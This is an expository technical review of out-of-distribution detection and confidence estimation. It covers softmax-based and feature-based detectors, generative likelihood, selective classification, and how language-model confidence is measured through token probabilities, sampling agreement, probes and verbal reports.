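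Their detector, COSTARR, uses both kinds of evidence. It multiplies each feature in the feature vector $h$ by its weight for the predicted class and appends the results to $h$. It then computes the cosine between this longer vector and the average such vector for that class. Finally, it rescales the cosine and the maximum logit to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies them together.

The measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images that the detector accepts and the network classifies correctly against the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts. With NINCO as the unfamiliar data and ResNet-50 as the network, the area was 0.664 for the MSP and 0.699 for COSTARR. A version of COSTARR with only the unweighted features reached 0.681, and one with only the weighted features reached 0.365. So the features that the logit discards contain useful information. The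 evidence that both kinds are needed is weaker on Hiera-H, a newer transformer. There the two reduced versions scored 0.809 and 0.807, almost as high as the full method's 0.812, while the MSP scored 0.760.

These results don't undermine the Familiarity Hypothesis as an explanation of the maximum logit and, with some allowance for the runner-up classes, of the MSP. The success of a different score doesn't change why the logits are low. But Dietterich and Guyer also claimed more broadly that the best deep detectors work by responding to a lack of familiarity, and that this is an inherent consequence of learning features without examples of the novel classes. The first part of that claim no longer looks right, because Mahalanobis++ and COSTARR can also respond to features that are present when they shouldn't be.

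The second half is harder to dismiss, because the surplus features are still learned ones. An okapi may stand out because it combines the stripes of a zebra with the head of a giraffe, both of which the network has learned from ImageNet or from pretraining. A detector can flag that combination as unusual. If a new animal differed from a known one only in a detail for which the network had no feature, the two would have the same feature vector, and the MSP, Mahalanobis++ and COSTARR would each give both animals the same score. Dietterich and Guyer suggest a separate detector that finds any interesting region of an image, whatever it shows. A region that looks like an object but activates few of the learned features would then be a sign of something new.

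## Uncertainty about the label and membership of the training distribution

Li and colleagues think there is a more basic problem than missing features. They think detectors built on an ordinary classifier fail because they measure the wrong thing. The MSP measures the classifier's confidence about which known class fits an input, but OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from the training distribution.

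### The argument

Their argument has four steps.

1. Training teaches a classifier only to tell the known classes apart, so its softmax output expresses label uncertainty, or doubt about which known class is right.
2. The aim of OOD detection is to find out where an input came from.
3. Label uncertainty and origin come apart in both directions. A familiar input can leave the classifier in doubt, and an unfamiliar one can get a confident answer.
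4. A detector based on label uncertainty therefore makes errors that no cleverer use of the same outputs can remove.

The difference is clear in symbols. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, $q(x)$ the density of unfamiliar ones, and $\pi$ the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}.$$

Softmax estimates the probability of each label, assuming the input belongs to one of the known classes. The probability that an input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), depends instead on what share of all inputs are unfamiliar and on how dense inputs like it are among the training data and among the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose half of all inputs are unfamiliar, and scrawls that could be a 1 or a 7 are ten times as dense among the training digits as among the unfamiliar images. Such a scrawl has only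 a 9% chance of being OOD, although the classifier gives its answer a probability of just 0.5. If pictures of shoes are a hundred times as dense among the unfamiliar images as among the training digits, a shoe has a 99% chance of being OOD, even if the classifier is 99% confident that it is a 7.

It is hard to dispute that softmax expresses label uncertainty, since the training loss rewards that. The aim of OOD detection is more debatable, because people choose it. Label uncertainty may not indicate whether an input came from the training distribution. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, which only experiments can show.

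### How often the two come apart

To study uncertainty about familiar inputs, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in which human annotators had found objects from several classes. If a photograph shows a computer on a desk, "computer" and "desk" are both good answers, so a classifier should divide its probability between them. Average uncertainty was much higher on these images than on other ImageNet images. The detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Because the familiar images were deliberately chosen to be hard, this AUROC reflects a case where the detectors fail rather than their overall performance.

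One test of confidence on unfamiliar inputs used a collection of photographs of textures. On the "striped" ones, every logit-based score did about as well as guessing. Some of the confidence on these might be justified, since a striped photograph could show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class. But the scores also did poorly in a wider comparison. Over 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for the MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy. With ResNet-50, the MSP's FPR95 was 77.4% on ImageNet-OOD, 66.2% on the textures and 70.3% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

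They also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The MSP's FPR95 was 95.6% when the OOD data were sentence pairs based on image captions, compared with 95% for a random score. But those pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and high confidence is reasonable wherever BART answers correctly. Pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset are a better test, and the MSP's FPR95 on them was 82.6%.

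Scores based on features have a related problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and it gave them almost the same features. The Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from those features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

To measure how much of the failure comes from this kind of overlap in ImageNet models, they trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because it wouldn't have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. They attributed the oracle's remaining errors to indistinguishable features and called them irreducible. That word is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't,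 and the network's earlier layers may contain information that the last layer lacks. GRAM, which uses those earlier layers, detected far more of the unfamiliar sorting-machine images than the MSP did.

The other part of the failure came from features that don't help distinguish OOD inputs from familiar ones. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the useful directions depended on the OOD dataset. For one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist worse. So the features often contain the necessary information, but the right directions can't be chosen without knowing which OOD inputs to expect.

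### Proposed repairs

#### Outlier exposure and an extra class

If the classifier has never learned to doubt unfamiliar inputs, one could teach it to. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on an additional dataset of outliers, for which the target is an equal probability for every class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big].$$

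Here $\ell$ is the usual training loss, $u$ gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that the detectors also worked on kinds of anomaly that were not in their training data.

Li and colleagues confirmed part of this. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on other photographs of CIFAR-10's own classes and on images of those classes with blur, fog and similar corruptions. The classifier had learned to give low confidence to a large set of images, which seems to have included changed pictures of things it should recognise. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure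 Detection*, cite earlier work showing that outlier exposure also doesn't help to catch ordinary errors, because it squeezes the confidences of familiar inputs together and so makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

A more direct repair is to add a class for "anything else". This changes what the classifier is trained to distinguish, but it requires examples of the new class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of everything else. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The network had only two kinds of outlier to learn from, so this test is harsher than a serious attempt would be. Rozumnyi and colleagues used names of lookalikes for a similar purpose, and this improved detection. How much an extra class helps therefore depends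 on how well someone can predict which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

#### Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers hold that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection should use epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from what the model has not learned. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still states that OOD detection requires accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers usually make these estimates with ensembles or Bayesian methods.

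Li and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which a Bayesian classifier is trained on unlimited photographs of cats and dogs. No uncertainty about its parameters remains, so its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for every input. A photograph of an aeroplane is still out of distribution, but a detector that relies on epistemic uncertainty can't distinguish it from a photograph of a cat or dog.

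The one-feature model used earlier to explain Bayesian last layers shows this effect. With a mean weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its confidence at a feature value of 10 was 0.829. A hundred times as much data would shrink the standard deviation to roughly 0.1. If the mean stayed at 1, the confidence would rise to 0.9998, close to the 0.99995 of ordinary training. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a Bayesian last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a model with a single set of weights.

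The thought experiment assumes that the data determine every parameter. This holds for a single layer on top of fixed features, but it need not hold for a whole network. Many settings of the weights could give the same predictions for every cat and dog but different predictions for aeroplanes, and no number of pet photographs would rule any of them out. The argument is therefore much stronger against Bayesian last layers than against ensembles of separately trained networks. But ensembles only measure disagreement about labels, so they miss any aeroplane that all the networks classify as a dog.

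#### Larger models

Detection improves slowly with scale. Li and colleagues tested models up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet. Even with this model's features, the oracle had an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, and the best real detector did worse. An AUROC near 0.95 would still be a great improvement on today's detectors, so the result could also be seen as encouraging. At that scale, detectors mainly lack a way to pick out the relevant features.

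Across 54 models, the MSP's AUROC generally rose with accuracy on ImageNet. But some of the best results came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images were taken. Those models' AUROC jumped with hardly any change in accuracy because the supposedly unfamiliar images had been in their pretraining data.

### Generative models and likelihood

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs without labels. It can estimate the density $p(x)$ of a new image, also called its likelihood. This seems like a direct way to tell whether the image resembles the training data.

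Likelihood can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs because a generative model can assign them higher likelihood than inputs like its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, while images of house numbers, which were not in its training data, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

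*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the unfamiliar images that receive higher likelihoods as "simpler" than the training set. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to variance. Suppose a model has learned the training distribution perfectly, with each pixel value following a standard normal distribution, and the unfamiliar images have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Their pixel values lie closer to the mean, where the density is highest, so their average log density is higher than that of the training images by $(1 - 0.25)/2 = 0.375$ per value.

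In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed checking whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data, not just high. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution lie about 55 units from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but almost no sample falls near it, so a typicality test would flag it. The test worked in several of the difficult cases. Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on what one measures. The centre is very unusual judged by its distance from zero, but ordinary judged by the average of its values, which is also close to zero for real samples.

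#### The wrong model can detect better

Li and colleagues also argue that even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$, the density of familiar inputs, does not give the probability that an input is unfamiliar. That probability, $P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$, depends on the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the density of unfamiliar inputs. In their example, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, $N(0,1)$, and unfamiliar inputs follow $N(2,1)$.

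Scoring by the true density $p(x)$ means ranking inputs by their distance from 0. Let $a$ be a random familiar input and $b$ a random unfamiliar one. The ranking is correct when $|a| < |b|$, which happens when $b-a$ and $b+a$ have the same sign. Both of these follow $N(2,2)$, and they are independent, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(\sqrt2)^2 + \big(1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\big)^2 = 0.855,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a value.

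A badly wrong model might put the mean of the familiar inputs far to the left, say at −10. Its density then falls from left to right over the whole range where inputs occur, so it ranks smaller inputs as more familiar. This ranking is correct whenever $a < b$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt2) = 0.921$.

The wrong model detects unfamiliar inputs better than the true density because its score increases with $x$, as does the ratio $q(x)/p(x) = e^{2x-2}$. The true density gives −3 and 3 the same score, although the density of familiar inputs is about 3,000 times that of unfamiliar ones at −3, and the density of unfamiliar inputs is about 55 times that of familiar ones at 3.

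However, the wrong model has the higher AUROC only because the unfamiliar inputs lie on the right. If they followed $N(-2,1)$, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079, and the true density's would still be 0.855. Someone who didn't know which side to expect would do better with the true density. The example proves that a better model of the training data needn't be a better detector, but it doesn't show that density is a poor default.

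Li and colleagues found the same tension in real networks. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a generative model of the features, with one bell-shaped cluster per class. As they replaced the measured covariance of ResNet-50's features with progressively cruder versions, this generative model fitted ImageNet less well but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed completely on textures.

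They add that a density can be too detailed. Suppose a training set has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats. Each dog breed is then a hundredth as common as each cat breed. A model that captures every breed would therefore score any dog as far more unusual than any cat, which is no help in detecting other animals.

### Flawed benchmarks

Some of the measured failure of softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs comes from errors in the tests. This weakens the evidence that confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether an input comes from the training distribution, but it doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

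Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found an extreme case in a test on scanned documents, where a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The detector measured how a document classifier's features changed when parts of the network were switched off. Memos served as the OOD class, but both the classifier's training data and the detector's reference set included memos. The detector correctly rated them as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as failure. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and that of the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

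This kind of leak doesn't seem to explain the results of Li and colleagues. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for it, and only one was flagged, a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Those two datasets are simply hard to tell apart. A more common flaw is that OOD images show classes the model was trained on, which makes a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran cites the NINCO paper, which found that more than half the images in some widely used test sets had this flaw. But ResNet-50 did worse on ImageNet-OOD than on textures or iNaturalist, even though ImageNet-OOD's classes were chosen not to overlap with ImageNet's, so contamination can't be the main cause there. Pretraining on the test images, as with ImageNet-21K, makes detectors look better than they are.

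Balachandran's corrected tests support the argument. On 19 tests without a leak, a linear classifier trained with labelled OOD examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors fitted only on familiar data generally did worse. The gap was 0.001 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and 0.287 for a held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware. Balachandran also proved that when unfamiliar features differ from familiar ones by a shift in their mean, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the shift relative to the normal variation, not on its direction. The distance falls short because it is fitted without unfamiliar examples, which would be needed to learn that direction.

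### An imperfect signal can still be useful

Another reply is that label uncertainty can be good evidence of whether an input came from the training distribution, even though the two are different, so detectors based on it can still be useful. Inputs that lack familiar features tend to get lower confidence, which is a reason to expect a correlation, and the MSP's AUROC of about 0.8 on ImageNet models confirms it.

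If 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with the average FPR95 of 66.5% flags 335 of them, along with 450 of the 9,000 familiar inputs. Among the inputs it accepts, the unfamiliar share falls from 10% to 7.2%. That might be useful in a photo library, where a mistake does little harm, but it would be a poor safeguard in a hospital.

Li and colleagues don't deny that these detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and they recommend extensive pretraining to anyone who must use one. They claim that the errors have a cause that refinements won't remove. The reply therefore weakens the argument that the whole approach is misguided because its errors can't be removed, but it doesn't show how to tell in advance when the correlation will fail.

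### If the aim is to avoid wrong answers

The strongest objection to the aim of detecting unfamiliar inputs is that people rarely care where an input came from for its own sake. They want to avoid acting on a wrong answer, and label uncertainty is plainly relevant to that.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, made this argument before Li and colleagues did. They imagine a classifier of apes and bears that receives a photograph of an ape from a breed missing from its training set. People may disagree about whether the photograph is an outlier, but "ape" is clearly the correct label. The usual OOD tests even reward a detector for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues propose judging detectors by the classifier's errors instead, using the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged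 over every possible share of inputs accepted. The MSP performed best overall when they compared methods on data including tissue slides, wildlife camera photographs, corrupted images and new classes.

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) examines systems that should reject both misclassified inputs and OOD inputs. Confusing an OOD image with a misclassified familiar image does no harm in this setting, since the system should reject both. In one test, which used a ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet classes, the energy score beat the MSP at ordinary OOD detection but was no better at separating OOD images from correctly classified ones. Its whole advantage came from giving misclassified familiar images higher scores, closer to those of correctly classified images. This improves the result of an OOD test but makes the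 system worse at avoiding wrong answers.

#### A rule with two parts

The best rule for rejecting both kinds of input is known, at least in theory. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) sets a cost $c_{\text{in}}$ for rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting an unfamiliar one, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting a familiar input with the wrong label. The system should reject $x$ when

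$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,\big(1 - \max_y P(y\mid x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

The first term is label uncertainty, which the MSP estimates. The second contains the density ratio that Li and colleagues ask for. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule from the same quantities.

Suppose $c_{\text{in}}$ is 0.2 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 0.3, so that a wrong label costs 0.5.

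| Input | Label uncertainty | Density ratio | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | Accept |
| Scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.253 | Reject |
| Shoe that gets 99% for "7" | 0.01 | 5 | 1.505 | Reject |

With only the first term, the system would still reject the scrawl but accept the shoe. So the objection is a partial defense. Low confidence on ambiguous familiar inputs is no longer a mistake, because the classifier may well get them wrong, but high confidence on unfamiliar inputs is as harmful as before.

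Low softmax confidence doesn't always mean that a classifier is likely to be wrong. When a photograph shows both a desk and a computer, the classifier may split probability between these two correct labels, and rejecting the photograph then has no benefit.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares an input's density among those the classifier gets right with its density among those it gets wrong, whatever the reason for the error. It therefore does not need to divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. This fits the practical aim well, but estimating the second density again requires knowing which inputs the classifier will get wrong.

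#### Catching errors

Scores designed for OOD detection are often worse than the MSP at catching a classifier's errors. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested how well 20 scores separate right from wrong answers on unusual images of ImageNet's classes, such as blurred photographs, drawings and especially difficult pictures. For ViT-B/16, the average AUROC was 0.854 for the MSP, 0.774 for the energy score and 0.423 for the Mahalanobis distance, under which wrong answers tended to look more trustworthy than right ones. Liu and colleagues found something similar for classifiers that recognise actions in video. The gap was largest on Kinetics-600, where the MSP reached 0.873 and the energy score 0.801, while on another of their four datasets the scores were about equal.

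Using the network's features can still improve detection slightly. Shin and Kim combined the MSP with a measure of how typical an image is of its predicted class, using only directions in feature space along which the training images vary little. This raised the average AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network where the MSP was weakest, and by less than 0.001 on ViT-B/16. They acknowledge that their method can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, as happened with the dogs that were mistaken for cats.

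#### One score or two

Since the best rule has two terms, a system might do better with two scores. Xia and Bouganis combine them in a way that protects the MSP's ability to catch errors:

$$C = -(1 - \text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-b(S - a)}\right).$$

Here $S$ is a score based on the features, such as the length of the feature vector, and a lower $C$ means less confidence. The parameter $a$ is three standard deviations below the average of $S$ on familiar data, and $b$ is one divided by that standard deviation. For an image with an average $S$, the formula multiplies the doubt, $1 - \text{MSP}$, by 1.05, which barely changes it. For an image six standard deviations below average, the formula multiplies the doubt by 21, so 0.01 becomes 0.21. On convolutional networks, the method matched or beat the MSP across a wide range of OOD datasets.

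Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an input only if it passes thresholds on two separate scores, one for belonging to the training distribution and one for having a trustworthy label. They measured the average error rate among accepted inputs, counting every accepted OOD image as an error. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, using the Mahalanobis distance alongside the MSP lowered this rate from 9.8% to 7.7% with far-OOD images, and from 24.1% to 22.6% with near-OOD images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding GRAM lowered it from 36.8% to 31.3% with far-OOD images, but only from 20.3% to 20.1% with near-OOD images.

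These gains partly support the objection that one number can't represent both kinds of doubt. They are also optimistic, because the measure uses the best pair of thresholds for each test set, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a more realistic test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then applied them to handwritten digits. They used the F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, which is high when a system accepts most correctly classified inputs and few others. The F1 score was 24.4 with the MSP alone and 26.0 with both scores. Thresholds chosen for the digits would have given 31.9, but the operators of a real system would have to know beforehand that digits were coming.

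## What counts as confidence in a language model

A language model computes a new softmax for every token it writes, so a ten-token answer has ten maximum softmax probabilities and none for the answer as a whole. Researchers obtain a confidence for the whole answer by combining the token probabilities, by comparing several answers to the same question, by asking the model how sure it is, or by reading its internal activations with a probe, a small classifier trained for that purpose. All of these measures are called "confidence", but they can give different results for the same answer.

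### The probability of the words

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so many researchers average the logarithms instead, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) do in *When to Trust Context*:

$$c = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

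Here $q$ is the question, $t_1$ to $t_L$ are the tokens of the answer, and $e^c$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Token probabilities measure how strongly the model favours a particular wording, so a right answer can have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase it.

| Probability | Who was the first US president? | When did a certain village hold its census? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | George Washington | 1996 |
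| 0.30 | Washington | 2006 |
| 0.15 | It was George Washington | 1986 |
| 0.10 | General George Washington | 2011 |
| 0.05 | John Adams | 1976 |

The most likely reply has a probability of 0.40 in both cases. But the first four replies about the president all mean Washington, and their probabilities add up to 0.95, while no year gets more than 0.40. The probability of a single reply therefore doesn't show whether the model is stating a well-known fact or guessing.

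Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of these questions. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Good calibration among the listed options therefore didn't mean that the model could judge whether any of them was right.

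Averaging over tokens can cause the opposite error. If a ten-token sentence contains a year with a probability of 0.40 and nine tokens that are almost certain, $e^c$ is 0.91, because the nine predictable tokens outweigh the doubtful year.

For short factual answers, high token confidence is a good sign that the model knows the fact. Zhou and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, and called a fact "highly known" if at least 85% of 32 sampled answers were correct. More than 88% of answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 concerned highly known facts. Invented citations are an exception. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) found that models gave higher token probabilities to made-up references than to real ones, probably because it is easier to produce a plausible author and year than to recall the details of a real paper.

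### Agreement among samples

Sampling several answers to the same question shows whether the model keeps returning to one of them. The simplest score is the share of extra samples that match the original answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the samples by meaning and then measures how widely they spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{m} p_m \log p_m,$$

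where $p_m$ is the total probability of the answers with meaning $m$, or their share of the samples. For the president, the two meanings have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.20. For the census, each year is its own meaning, and the entropy is 1.39. Without the grouping, it would be 1.39 for both.

Low semantic entropy is evidence that one answer dominates, but that answer may be a misconception that the model repeats every time. High semantic entropy doesn't always indicate ignorance either. A model asked to name any prime number could give a different right answer each time.

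### Verbal confidence and P(True)

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, such as "90%". Users can get this verbal confidence from any model that produces text, even if its developer hides the token probabilities. It could reflect an assessment of the answer, or only how people usually express confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues used a method, P(True), that lies between verbal confidence and token probability. They have the model propose an answer, then show it the question and that answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token for "true". Because it concerns whether the answer is correct, it depends much less on how many ways the answer can be phrased.

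Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. It improved when the prompt contained 20 solved examples, and on short-answer questions it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more accurate than average, and the difference grew with model size. (Some later papers use the name P(True) for a number that the model states in a second reply, which is really a form of verbal confidence.)

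Verbal and token-based confidence don't contain quite the same information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the calibration error across four models ranged from 0.16 to 0.27 for verbal confidence and from 0.03 to 0.11 for token-based confidence. The token-based measure had been recalibrated, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. Adding verbal confidence to the token-based measure still improved predictions of when the models would decline to answer.

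### Probes and P(IK)

To build a simple probe for correctness, researchers record the activations $h$ while a model answers many questions, and compute the average for right answers, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and for wrong ones, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. The score for a new answer is

$$s = h \cdot (\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A high score from the probe means that the activations resemble those for right answers. This is evidence that the activations contain information related to correctness, whether or not the model uses that information when generating text. The probe may also have learned something else that separates right answers from wrong ones, such as how hard the question is for anyone.

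A probe and a verbal report can differ partly because asking for the report changes the model's activations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for four moods, such as happy versus sad, and followed eight models through 100 conversations each. Asking a model to rate its mood moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of its last reply moved it just as far. The ratings were much more closely related to the probe's score after the question than before it. These probes measured mood, but a question about confidence could change the activations in the same way.

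Kadavath and colleagues trained a language model to predict, before it answers a question, the probability that it knows the answer. They call this probability P(IK), short for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label. This method is related to probing, but training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

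One version was trained on trivia alone, and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the model usually got right from the rest.

| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
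| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia version did better than chance on every new task, but it was poorly calibrated on them. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On LAMBADA the trivia version scored 0.431, because it gave low probabilities on almost every question. On arithmetic, its ranking was excellent but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks.

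### What preference training does to calibration

Pretraining teaches a model only to predict text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning that rewards answers people prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

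Pretraining and reinforcement learning reward different probabilities. Pretraining uses the same loss as a classifier, so if the evidence favours option A by 60% to 40%, the best probability for A is 0.6. In reinforcement learning, suppose the model chooses an option and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. Choosing A 60% of the time gives an average reward of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while choosing it every time gives 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although the evidence for A hasn't changed.

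Much of this damage is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models seemed very badly calibrated after preference training, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the same pattern in more recent models, based on successive training stages of four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training raised average confidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points relative to accuracy, which hardly changed. After temperature scaling, both the calibration error and the AUROC were almost the same as before preference training, so the training had mostly exaggerated the probabilities without changing their order much.

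Temperature scaling needs access to the token probabilities, however, and can't directly correct a number that the model states in text.

### How accurate verbal confidence was in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer and a probability on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, guessing at random and stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

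Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point: GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. All three companies have since released newer models.

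A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got a Brier score of 0.105, nearly the same as the best models. But the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every answer. The volunteer's confidence therefore added more information than Gemini's did. But one person's results are weak evidence about people in general, and some of the questions made it obvious when to state 25%.

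#### Trivia and the wording of the question

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three measures on the same questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia with known answers. They tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions and dropped one whose answer was in dispute. These are the AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones:

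| Measure | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated in a second reply | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Verbal confidence did very well. Agreement did much worse because the models often repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, all three extra samples gave the same answer. A right answer can at best tie with those four, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC, so those errors limited agreement's AUROC to at most 0.78. All these figures are rough because there were so few errors. Moving a single wrong answer from the bottom of DeepSeek's ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.11.

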